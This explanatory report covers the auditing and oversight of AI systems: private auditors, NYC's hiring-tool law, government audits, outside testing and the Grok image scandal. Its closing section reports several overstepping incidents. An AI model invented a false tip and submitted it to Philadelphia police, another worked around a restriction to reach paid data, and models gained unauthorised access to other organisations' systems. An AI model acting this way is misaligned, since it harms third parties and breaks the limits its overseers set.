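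Overseeing auditors seems to improve their work. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. One study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors it could not inspect, most of whom were abroad. This was not an experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

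Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also recommend that an oversight board set rules for auditors and discipline those who break them. In their survey, which predates the first EU audits, they noted that the draft law described auditors as independent but let platforms choose and pay them.

### Private auditors with a public overseer

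A more recent proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), accepts private auditing and aims to make it trustworthy. Outside experts would verify the safety and security claims of companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The auditors, which could be businesses or non-profits, would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would see confidential material.

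The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

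A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would oversee the auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The case for private auditors is that governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to keep up with AI. Brundage and colleagues object to relying entirely on government, but would still give it an important role. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a larger market for audits. However, contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

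The Gujarat experiment supports part of this plan. The High Court had turned to private auditors because government inspections were failing, and those auditors reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed. However, auditors could already lose their accreditation under the old system, and 29 per cent of readings were still false. An overseer needs a way to detect false reports, such as backchecks, before it can punish them.

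The plan is less definite about who chooses and pays. It calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when staff move between auditors and AI companies. It says that alternatives to payment by the audited company should be explored urgently, but its recommended next steps include neither a central fund nor assigned auditors. Judged by the standard of the Gujarat reforms, the plan leaves the original conflict of interest largely in place.

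Companies may also refuse to be audited. The plan relies partly on incentives such as government purchasing rules and insurance to persuade them. In Gujarat audits were compulsory, and a plant that failed to submit one risked closure, yet about 30 per cent of plants in the sample submitted none in a given year. Some were ineligible or had closed, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that submitted nothing. If AI audits were voluntary and strict, the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to decline.

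### Who funds the evaluators of frontier models

The main evaluators of frontier models are funded in different ways. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. METR, a non-profit, has relied on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations, though developers have given it free access to their models. Other evaluators work for developers under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the terms on which developers grant access to confidential information. Outsiders therefore cannot draw up a full account of who pays whom.

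Funding evaluators through donations removes the conflict of interest created by fees, but an evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that can refuse it access next time. Random assignment in Gujarat dealt with this problem too, because a plant could not turn its auditor away.

### What a similar reform would require for AI

A regulator or an oversight board would have to assign the auditors. In the EU, the Commission could pick each platform's auditor at random from an accredited list, after excluding firms that sell the platform other services. The list would have to include more specialists in testing algorithms, because choosing at random among three accounting firms with similar methods would change little. Assignments should probably last several years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.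 Frontier developers would also have to show their most valuable secrets to auditors they had not chosen, so the system would need strict confidentiality rules and a narrow right to object.

A levy on the audited companies could fund the central pool. The Gujarat experiment did not test this, because the researchers raised the money themselves. The fee must cover a proper audit, and it would be harder to set than in Gujarat, where the regulator already had a list of charges for each type of sample. The overseer could price each audit by the number and difficulty of the tests it requires.

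The backcheck is the hardest part to copy for AI systems. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days apart. An AI system may change in that time, so the company would have to preserve the exact version and settings that the auditor tested. A second team could then repeat a random fifth of the tests without telling the auditor which ones.

Many AI systems also give different answers to the same input, so even honest test results will differ somewhat. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of test questions, and the auditor and the second team each ask it 1,000 of them. Their results will differ by one percentage point or more about a third of the time, but by two points or more only about 4 times in 100. If the auditor reports 1 per cent and the second team finds 5, chance is very unlikely to be the reason, and the auditor would need to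 explain the difference.

This works for anything that a test can count, such as harmful answers or the pass rates of older and younger job applicants, but not for a judgement such as whether a platform has taken "reasonable" measures against a risk. A second auditor could review the same evidence and make their own judgement, but a disagreement would not show that either auditor was dishonest. Paying auditors to agree might also teach them to write whatever they expect a colleague to write.

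An overseer could also backcheck an auditor by planting a known fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the overseer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the overseer could give the auditor a test copy of a system with a fault built in, such as a rule that marks down older applicants. An auditor who misses it may be careless, incompetent or dishonest, any of which gives the overseer reason to act. The company would have to help prepare the copy, and the staff involved would need to keep the fault secret from the auditor.

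A regulator could also check, at little cost, whether results across many reports cluster just above the passing mark. If hiring tools must reach a ratio of 0.8 between the pass rates of two groups, and most auditors report ratios between 0.80 and 0.85, someone should repeat the tests. Clustering alone would not prove fraud, because makers may adjust their tools until they just pass. In Gujarat, backchecks were the only way to distinguish between these two explanations.

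## What government checks on AI have found and missed

New York City already makes employers publish ratios of this kind. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates. An employer may use such a tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

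The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. In the worked example in the city's rules, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex and for combinations of sex and race.

In the city's example, only the ratio for Native American women, 0.79, is below the usual warning level of 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because ratios for small groups can change this much, the rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. These women are 0.7 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio below the warning level.

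For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the ten highest scorers, the only people the employer will interview, are all men.

The required audit does not cover age or disability, so it would have been little help to the older applicants who are suing Workday. The law also sets no pass mark. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces it, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers need not take any specific action whatever the audit shows, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The agency does not approve auditors either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024)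 points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Looking for the published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 they searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The searches, together with emails to the employers, turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5 per cent) had published an audit.

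The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have published a report where the students could not find it. The city's definition also lets employers avoid the law's requirements. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

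An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The students' search was limited in two ways. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students could not see notices sent only to applicants because they did not submit applications. But a report that a trained student cannot find in half an hour is not much use to an ordinary applicant, so it does little to serve the law's purpose.

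### Why an employer might hide a bad result

The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers may be hiding bad results. Wright and colleagues cannot prove the second explanation, but their evidence is what one would expect if it were true. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

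The law itself gives employers a reason to do so. A low ratio breaks no city rule, but publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim under other laws. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for failing to comply at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 for each of 365 days. (Missing notices to individual candidates count as separate violations and could raise the total.)

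Suppose that publishing a low ratio carries a 5 per cent risk of a lawsuit that costs $2 million, an expected cost of $100,000. If the city checks 2 per cent of employers and can prove a violation in one check out of ten, the expected fine for publishing nothing is 0.02 × 0.1 × $547,500, or about $1,100. Even if the city checked every employer, the expected fine would be only $54,750, so publishing nothing would still cost less. The city would have to get better at proving violations as well as check more often. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a duty to publish can fail to persuade the employers whose results matter most.

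### Complaints that did not arrive

DCWP asks people who suspect a violation to complain through its website or the city's 311 telephone line. The complaint should include the name and type of the tool, any notice the applicant received and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice may not know that the employer used a tool, or which one, so a failure to give notice is especially hard to report.

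DCWP handles only missing audits and notices, and refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A person whom a tool has treated unfairly may have no case for DCWP, because an employer complies with Local Law 144 if it publishes its impact ratios and sends the required notices, even when the ratios show a large disparity.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then headed DCWP, told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Employers may have been obeying the law, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published evidence that complaints might not be reaching the agency. The comptroller's staff had telephoned 311 posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls went to the wrong place and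 never reached DCWP, according to a law firm's summary (DLA Piper (2026), *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*). The city told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

These callers were trying to report a supposed violation they had already noticed, so the failure was in reporting rather than detection. Better call handling would fix that, but it would not help applicants who never learn that software rejected them.

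### One problem or seventeen

The comptroller also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public.

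If all 17 potential violations are real, DCWP caught about 6 per cent of what another government auditor found in the same material. DCWP already had the reports, so the failure would be in recognising and proving violations. But it refused to commit to investigating the 17 fully, so nobody has established how many would be upheld at a hearing. The 32 companies were also unusual in having published anything. The comparison leaves out employers that published no audit, where the most serious violations are likely to be.

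The comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the agency decided whether companies had broken the law without using its formal workbook for such reviews or asking the city's technology office for help, although both were available. The agency proved so few violations that it had little basis for penalties. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions as rare, with no follow-up to make sure that employers had fixed the problem.

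Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller, however, found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used it. If the comptroller is right, the city chose to rely on complaints and could change that without a new law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It refused to set up a process for finding unreported violations or to study why it received so few complaints. Its refusal to study the lack of complaints is hard to defend, because its belief that most employers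 comply rests partly on that lack.

Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper, which advises employers, gives the same main figures.

### A tougher agency since 2026

The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, and more staff. In May 2026 Levine reported a budget of about $78.5 million and an authorised staff of 561, the highest ever, of whom 409 were in post (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed many legal actions and millions of dollars in settlements over matters such as delivery workers' pay, hidden fees and used cars, but none of the cases he listed concerned Local Law 144.

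There are signs that this could change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes the commissioner's AI strategy as enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, notes that the agency has a new research and analytics division and that its commissioner can issue subpoenas. The warning advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

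A subpoena could deal with null compliance by giving investigators an employer's software contracts, settings and instructions to recruiters. Investigators could then judge whether the law applies, which students using only a web browser cannot do. A bill introduced in the City Council in May 2026 would instead strengthen the complaint route by creating an office of AI oversight inside DCWP with its own online portal (Hoodline, 2026).

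### Auditors who could demand the records

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and performance, reported on nine algorithms that public bodies were using in their daily work. The court has a legal right to the records of the bodies it audits, so it did not have to search websites for information.

The Court grouped its criteria under four headings: governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as limits on who can change the system. All four included ethical requirements. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements.

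No outsider could have established some of the failures. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecast where and when crime was likely. The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to assess passport photographs but could not verify for itself that the algorithm judged them correctly. A supplier had developed the system, and the office and the supplier had not properly agreed who was responsible for what.

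Access to records solved much of the problem of proof, but the Court mostly proved that safeguards were missing. If a police force has never tested a system for bias, the system may be biased or fair, and only a test would show which. The Court also cannot fine a ministry or order it to switch off an algorithm. It reports to ministers and parliament, so any sanction or repair depends on their political decisions.

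In October 2024 the Court published a broader survey, in which 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems. The earlier audit had examined nine systems, but in more depth. The surveyed organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only about 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. Because the survey relied on self-reporting, it could not count AI that organisations did not know they were using.

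In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported similar gaps in the use of AI at four state agencies, which dealt with ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2024. Government Technology reports that the agencies used AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' telephone calls and detecting fraudulent driving licences. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* says the comptroller found no inventory of systems, limited training and inadequate safeguards. Each agency had largely been left to regulate its own use of AI.

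As in the Netherlands, the auditors found risks in how the agencies managed their systems. They did not show that any system had flagged the wrong prisoner's call or the wrong driver's licence. An inventory would be a first step towards finding such errors, because auditors cannot test a system that nobody has listed.

Repeated audits can show whether anything has improved. The comptroller examined New York City's own use of AI in 2023 and again in 2026. City & State (2026) reports that the city was still relying on its agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That increase could reflect better reporting, more use of AI, or both.

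### Paperwork and outcomes

A check on an AI system can cover paperwork, meaning whether the required documents and procedures exist, or outcomes, meaning what the system does to people. New York City's Local Law 144 combines the two. A private auditor measures an outcome, the tool's selection rates, but the city checks only whether the employer obtained the audit, published it and sent the notices. No public body routinely checks whether the published ratios are correct or acts on them if they are low.

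The Indonesian road auditors, too, mostly found faults in paperwork, and measuring the theft required engineers. An equivalent check of a hiring tool would involve recalculating the ratios from the employer's raw data and rerunning the tool on a sample of real applications. Finding a missing document is still useful, because nobody can measure the outcome without records.

### What the EU AI Act allows authorities to demand

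The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with proof by giving powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools for filtering job applications, these authorities can demand full access to the maker's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

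The Act also treats scope differently from New York. A maker may exempt a system on the high-risk list by concluding that it does not pose a significant risk, but it must write down its reasons and give them to the authorities on request. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. An authority that finds no compliance documents can therefore ask why, whereas Wright and colleagues could only guess why documents were missing.

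The penalties are much larger too. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for using a prohibited system, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for most other violations, whichever is higher in each case. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 per cent is €300 million, several hundred times the yearly maximum that Wright and colleagues calculated for New York.

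These powers matter only once there are duties to enforce. The Act's bans, for example on AI that infers employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, have applied since February 2025. The duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those companies began a year later. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for hiring tools and similar systems to December 2027 at the latest. Such a delay affects the step of proof most, because an authority cannot fault a maker for lacking records it had no duty to keep.

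### Are these checks just new and short of staff?

Local Law 144 was the first law of its kind, and defenders of government checks can fairly say it was bound to have problems. Mayuga testified that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when it took on the law. The agency also had to define a bias audit before it could enforce the requirement, and its rules went through two rounds of public comment. The comptroller's audit covered only the first two years of enforcement.

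A shortage of staff and training explains some of the failures better than others. More staff could inspect more employers, and training could help them recognise a poor audit. But directing telephone calls to the right agency costs little, and the technology office was available without a new budget. The law and its rules also do not cover age or require an employer to act on a low ratio, and more inspectors would not change that.

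The audits of government AI, however, show that government auditors can find problems when they have the records and look for themselves. A small team with access to records found serious gaps in six of nine Dutch algorithms, and the comptroller's staff found many more potential violations than the city did at the same 32 companies.

### Deterrence without a control group

None of these cases had a control group, which limits what they can show about deterrence. No employers were randomly exempted from Local Law 144, and those that published audits chose to do so. If their tools are fairer than average, the law may have made them fairer, or employers with fair tools may have been more willing to publish. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

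The comptroller did not need a control group to find that test calls were misdirected and that two reviews of the same companies reached different results. There is also a little evidence that the law changed behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it complied by not using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. This is a limited form of deterrence, but the employer removed the tools instead of making them fairer, and the law does not require a bias audit of the recruiters who replaced them.

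The city could test deterrence with powers it already has. It could pick 400 employers, warn a random half that it will demand their records in six months, and then compare how many in each half publish an audit. If 5 per cent of the unwarned employers and 15 per cent of the warned ones did so, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. To learn whether the tools had also become fairer, the city would need selection rates from all 400 employers, including those that published nothing.

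## Which harms outside watchdogs can detect

Campaign groups, journalists and academics rely on what a system shows the public, what its users are willing to share, and what its owner releases or loses control of, because they cannot subpoena a company's records as a city agency can. With this material they can detect some harms within days, but others stay hidden.

### Methods of outside testing

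The simplest method is to send test inputs to a system and record the outputs. This needs only black-box access, and it works best when the tester already knows the right answers. It can prove that a fault exists, but the share of tests that fail may be a poor measure of how often ordinary users encounter the fault, because their inputs differ from the tester's.

Matched pairs are test inputs that differ in only one respect, like the two iTutorGroup applications with different birth dates. Twitter users ran a similar test on software that cropped photographs for the timeline, posting pictures with a Black face at one end and a white face at the other to see which one the software kept. Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the algorithm for most image previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). A pair isolates the effect of one feature, but the tester has to repeat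 it many times if the system gives varying answers to the same input.

Fake accounts are useful for testing services whose output depends on the user's history, such as video feeds. A tester can open two accounts that differ only in the stated age, have a script watch the same videos on both, and compare what the service recommends next. This can show that the service treats a 13-year-old like an adult. But scripts don't behave quite like people, and platforms often forbid such accounts and delete the ones they find.

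Donated data comes from real users, who install a browser extension or hand over their history. For a 2021 study of YouTube, the Mozilla Foundation recruited more than 37,000 volunteers to report videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71 per cent of the videos they reported, but the share of all recommendations that people regret could still be tiny. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

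Freedom of information laws let anyone ask a public body for documents. These requests can reveal systems that outsiders couldn't test, but they are slow and rarely produce documents from private companies. Leaked files can show what a company knew, which testing its product can't. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. But the person who leaks files chooses which ones to release, and outsiders usually can't repeat the research.

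If a product is closed, testers sometimes examine a public component instead. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit of the exam-monitoring software Proctorio that tested OpenCV, open-source code that Proctorio relies on. The finished product might correct a fault in the component or make it worse. They also cite researchers who held workshops with front-line workers and families affected by child welfare algorithms. Workshops can uncover harms nobody had thought to test for, but they can't show how common those harms are.

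### How many queries a rare harm takes

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 queries. The chance that a tester sees at least one case in n random queries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

where r is the rate of harm, here 0.0001. A thousand queries give a chance of about 10 per cent, and 10,000 queries give 63 per cent. A 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 queries. As a shortcut, testers can divide 3 by the rate of harm.

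The calculation assumes that the queries are a random sample of real use, that each is independent of the others, and that the tester recognises every harmful answer. A tester who recognises only half of the harmful answers needs about 60,000 queries. Random sampling is the hardest condition to meet, because only the company knows what its users ask.

Testers need far fewer questions if they know where to look. If dangerous advice appears mostly in answers about mixing medicines, and 1 in 100 of those answers is dangerous, asking about 300 such questions is usually enough to find an example.

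Measuring how often an AI system gives harmful answers takes far more work than finding one such answer. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a tester needs about a million random queries to collect roughly 100 harmful answers, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. At that rate, a service that handles a billion queries a day would give 100,000 harmful answers daily. Users would therefore encounter the fault long before most testers did, and outsiders would probably hear of it quickly if users could recognise it as a fault.

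### How many applicants a small gap takes

Suppose a hiring filter selects 10 per cent of younger applicants and 8 per cent of older ones, a ratio of 0.8. The number of people needed in each group to detect this gap is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two selection rates. The 1.96 sets the test at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 0.84 gives it 80 per cent power, which means that it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.10 and 0.08, the result is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group. With only 500 per group, the test would miss the gap about 80 per cent of the time.

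The formula assumes that applicants are independent. A gap among real applicants might also reflect different qualifications. Invented applications avoid that problem, but an employer would notice 6,400 of them, so testers spread them over many employers. Their result measures the average across those employers, not any one employer's filter.

If testers could see the filter's scores, they would need far fewer applications. Two copies of an application that differ only in age should get the same score. If the software always gives identical applications the same score, one discrepancy proves that age affected the score in that case. The maker could run this test in an afternoon. It may also have enough real applications for the statistical test, if it knows the applicants' ages.

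### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so they knew the correct answer for each one. They then sorted the faces by skin type. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men but 21 to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women.

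Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos:

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% |

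All three named companies had released new versions and cut their errors sharply, while the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, still had error rates like those of the named companies a year earlier. This is good evidence that the exposure mattered, but the comparison covered only five companies, and the researchers chose which to name rather than selecting them at random. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's error rates in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies may also have already been developing better products. However, Amazon and Kairos could read the first study too, and if it prompted them to improve, the comparison understates its effect.

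Amazon also released an updated version of its software after the 2019 study named the company. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several facial analysis tasks on a new set of photographs. For both Amazon and Microsoft, the differences between groups were smallest in gender classification, the task on which both had been publicly audited. The paper suggests that public audits may lead companies to fix only the task that the auditors tested. The Indonesian audits raised a similar concern because officials' relatives got more of the jobs that the auditors did not check.

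A company could tune its software to the test photographs. The new photographs in *Saving Face* offer some protection against this, since the improvement carried over to faces outside the original test. But improving gender classification does not prevent other facial recognition errors, such as matching an innocent person to a suspect's photograph.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, and investigated people with high scores. Outsiders could not test the model with their own inputs because it ran only inside the city's administration. Recipients did not see their scores, and those under investigation could not tell whether other people in the same position had avoided investigation.

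Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model itself through records requests and published their analysis in 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender and language skills. Because the journalists had the model file (a form of white-box access), they could test it on hypothetical people, changing one characteristic at a time. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch could raise a person's score.

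The journalists applied the matched-pair method to the score instead of the city's final decision, so they did not need thousands of cases to separate the effect of the software from that of the officials who used it. A higher score for one group does not prove unfairness, since that group might break the rules more often. To find out whether it does, an auditor would need the results of investigations into people picked at random.

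The journalists could explain in detail how the model worked, but their study did not stop it, because Rotterdam had already suspended it in 2021 after an official audit criticised it. A records request also depends on a public body that keeps the file and agrees, or is forced, to release it, while private employers have no duty to release theirs.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok's account posted the altered images publicly, so victims could recognise themselves and anyone could see which software had made the images. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) shows that news organisations were reporting users' complaints by 3 January. Outsiders could establish that the harm existed without sampling Grok's output,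 but its scale was unknown.

Several outsiders then tried to measure it. An independent researcher, Genevieve Oh, calculated that 85 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. The campaign group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports. The two largest estimates came from *The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, describe both:

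| | *The New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | sexualised images of women | sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | at least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | at least 1.8 million | just over 3 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection of the results. A company that collects posts on X supplied the total number of images Grok had posted, which was more than 4.4 million in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

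CCDH also used AI to help classify its sample. It found 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of them apparently of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up from the sample to a total of 4.6 million images, CCDH estimated that more than 23,000 were sexualised images of children.

Sampling error explains little of the gap between the two estimates. CCDH's 65 per cent is based on 20,000 random images, so its margin of error is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 cases, and the data are compatible with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 images. These margins exclude classification errors.

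The definitions differed more, since CCDH included men and children and counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, in sexual positions, or with fluid meant to look sexual. Neither definition excluded images made with consent, so the totals may include images that people requested of themselves. But even the lower estimate far exceeds the 43,000 videos that one of the largest deepfake forums hosted at its peak.

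On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The following week X announced that the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private, where CCDH and the newspaper could not have counted them. In June *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit images on Grok's platform.

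Regulators in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States moved quickly at first, and had begun investigations before the newspaper published the two large estimates on 22 January. The estimates therefore cannot have prompted those investigations or X's first restrictions. Victims' complaints, news reports and smaller counts such as Oh's came earlier, but the timing alone cannot show which of them had an effect.

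Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and kept it open after X announced new measures (Ofcom, 2026). Before Ofcom can make a final decision against a company, it must hear the company's case, issue a provisional decision with its evidence, and let the company respond again. Replying to a Freedom of Information request received on 7 January, Ofcom confirmed that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI, which makes Grok. In September, Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the X investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

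### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder through their website's form for such cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, had invented the tip's claim that the sender recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near the scene.

Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The exercise was internal, but it involved a model already in public use and a real website.

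Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it labelled as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

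Even a careful reader of the tip would have had little reason to suspect an AI model. The tip did not mention Claude or Anthropic, and police tip lines receive vague and mistaken messages from people too. It was also the only such tip on record, so there was no pattern to notice. If it had reached a detective, the detective might have spent time on it and then dismissed it as an ordinary false lead.

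Anthropic disclosed the tip in a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes other cases, such as a model working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders have to take most of the assessment on trust.

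Anthropic can search records of its models' activity for incidents on a scale that no outsider can match. After its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, the company scanned roughly 481 million of these records, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It first flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed.

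The company's own searches could also miss incidents. An earlier scan of about 141,000 records had found three incidents but missed a fourth, which Anthropic noticed while assembling records to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Preparing for outside review therefore helped expose an incident that METR could not have found on its own.

### Four conditions for detection

These cases suggest that outsiders who test a system themselves need output they can see, a known standard to compare it with, and enough cases to separate a pattern from chance. If they rely on complaints, the victims must also know, or at least suspect, that AI was involved.

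| Case | Visible output | Standard of comparison | Enough cases | Victims who know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | yes | the person's known gender | 1,270 photographs | not needed, since testers supplied the photographs |
| Grok images | yes, in public posts | the original photograph | millions | yes |
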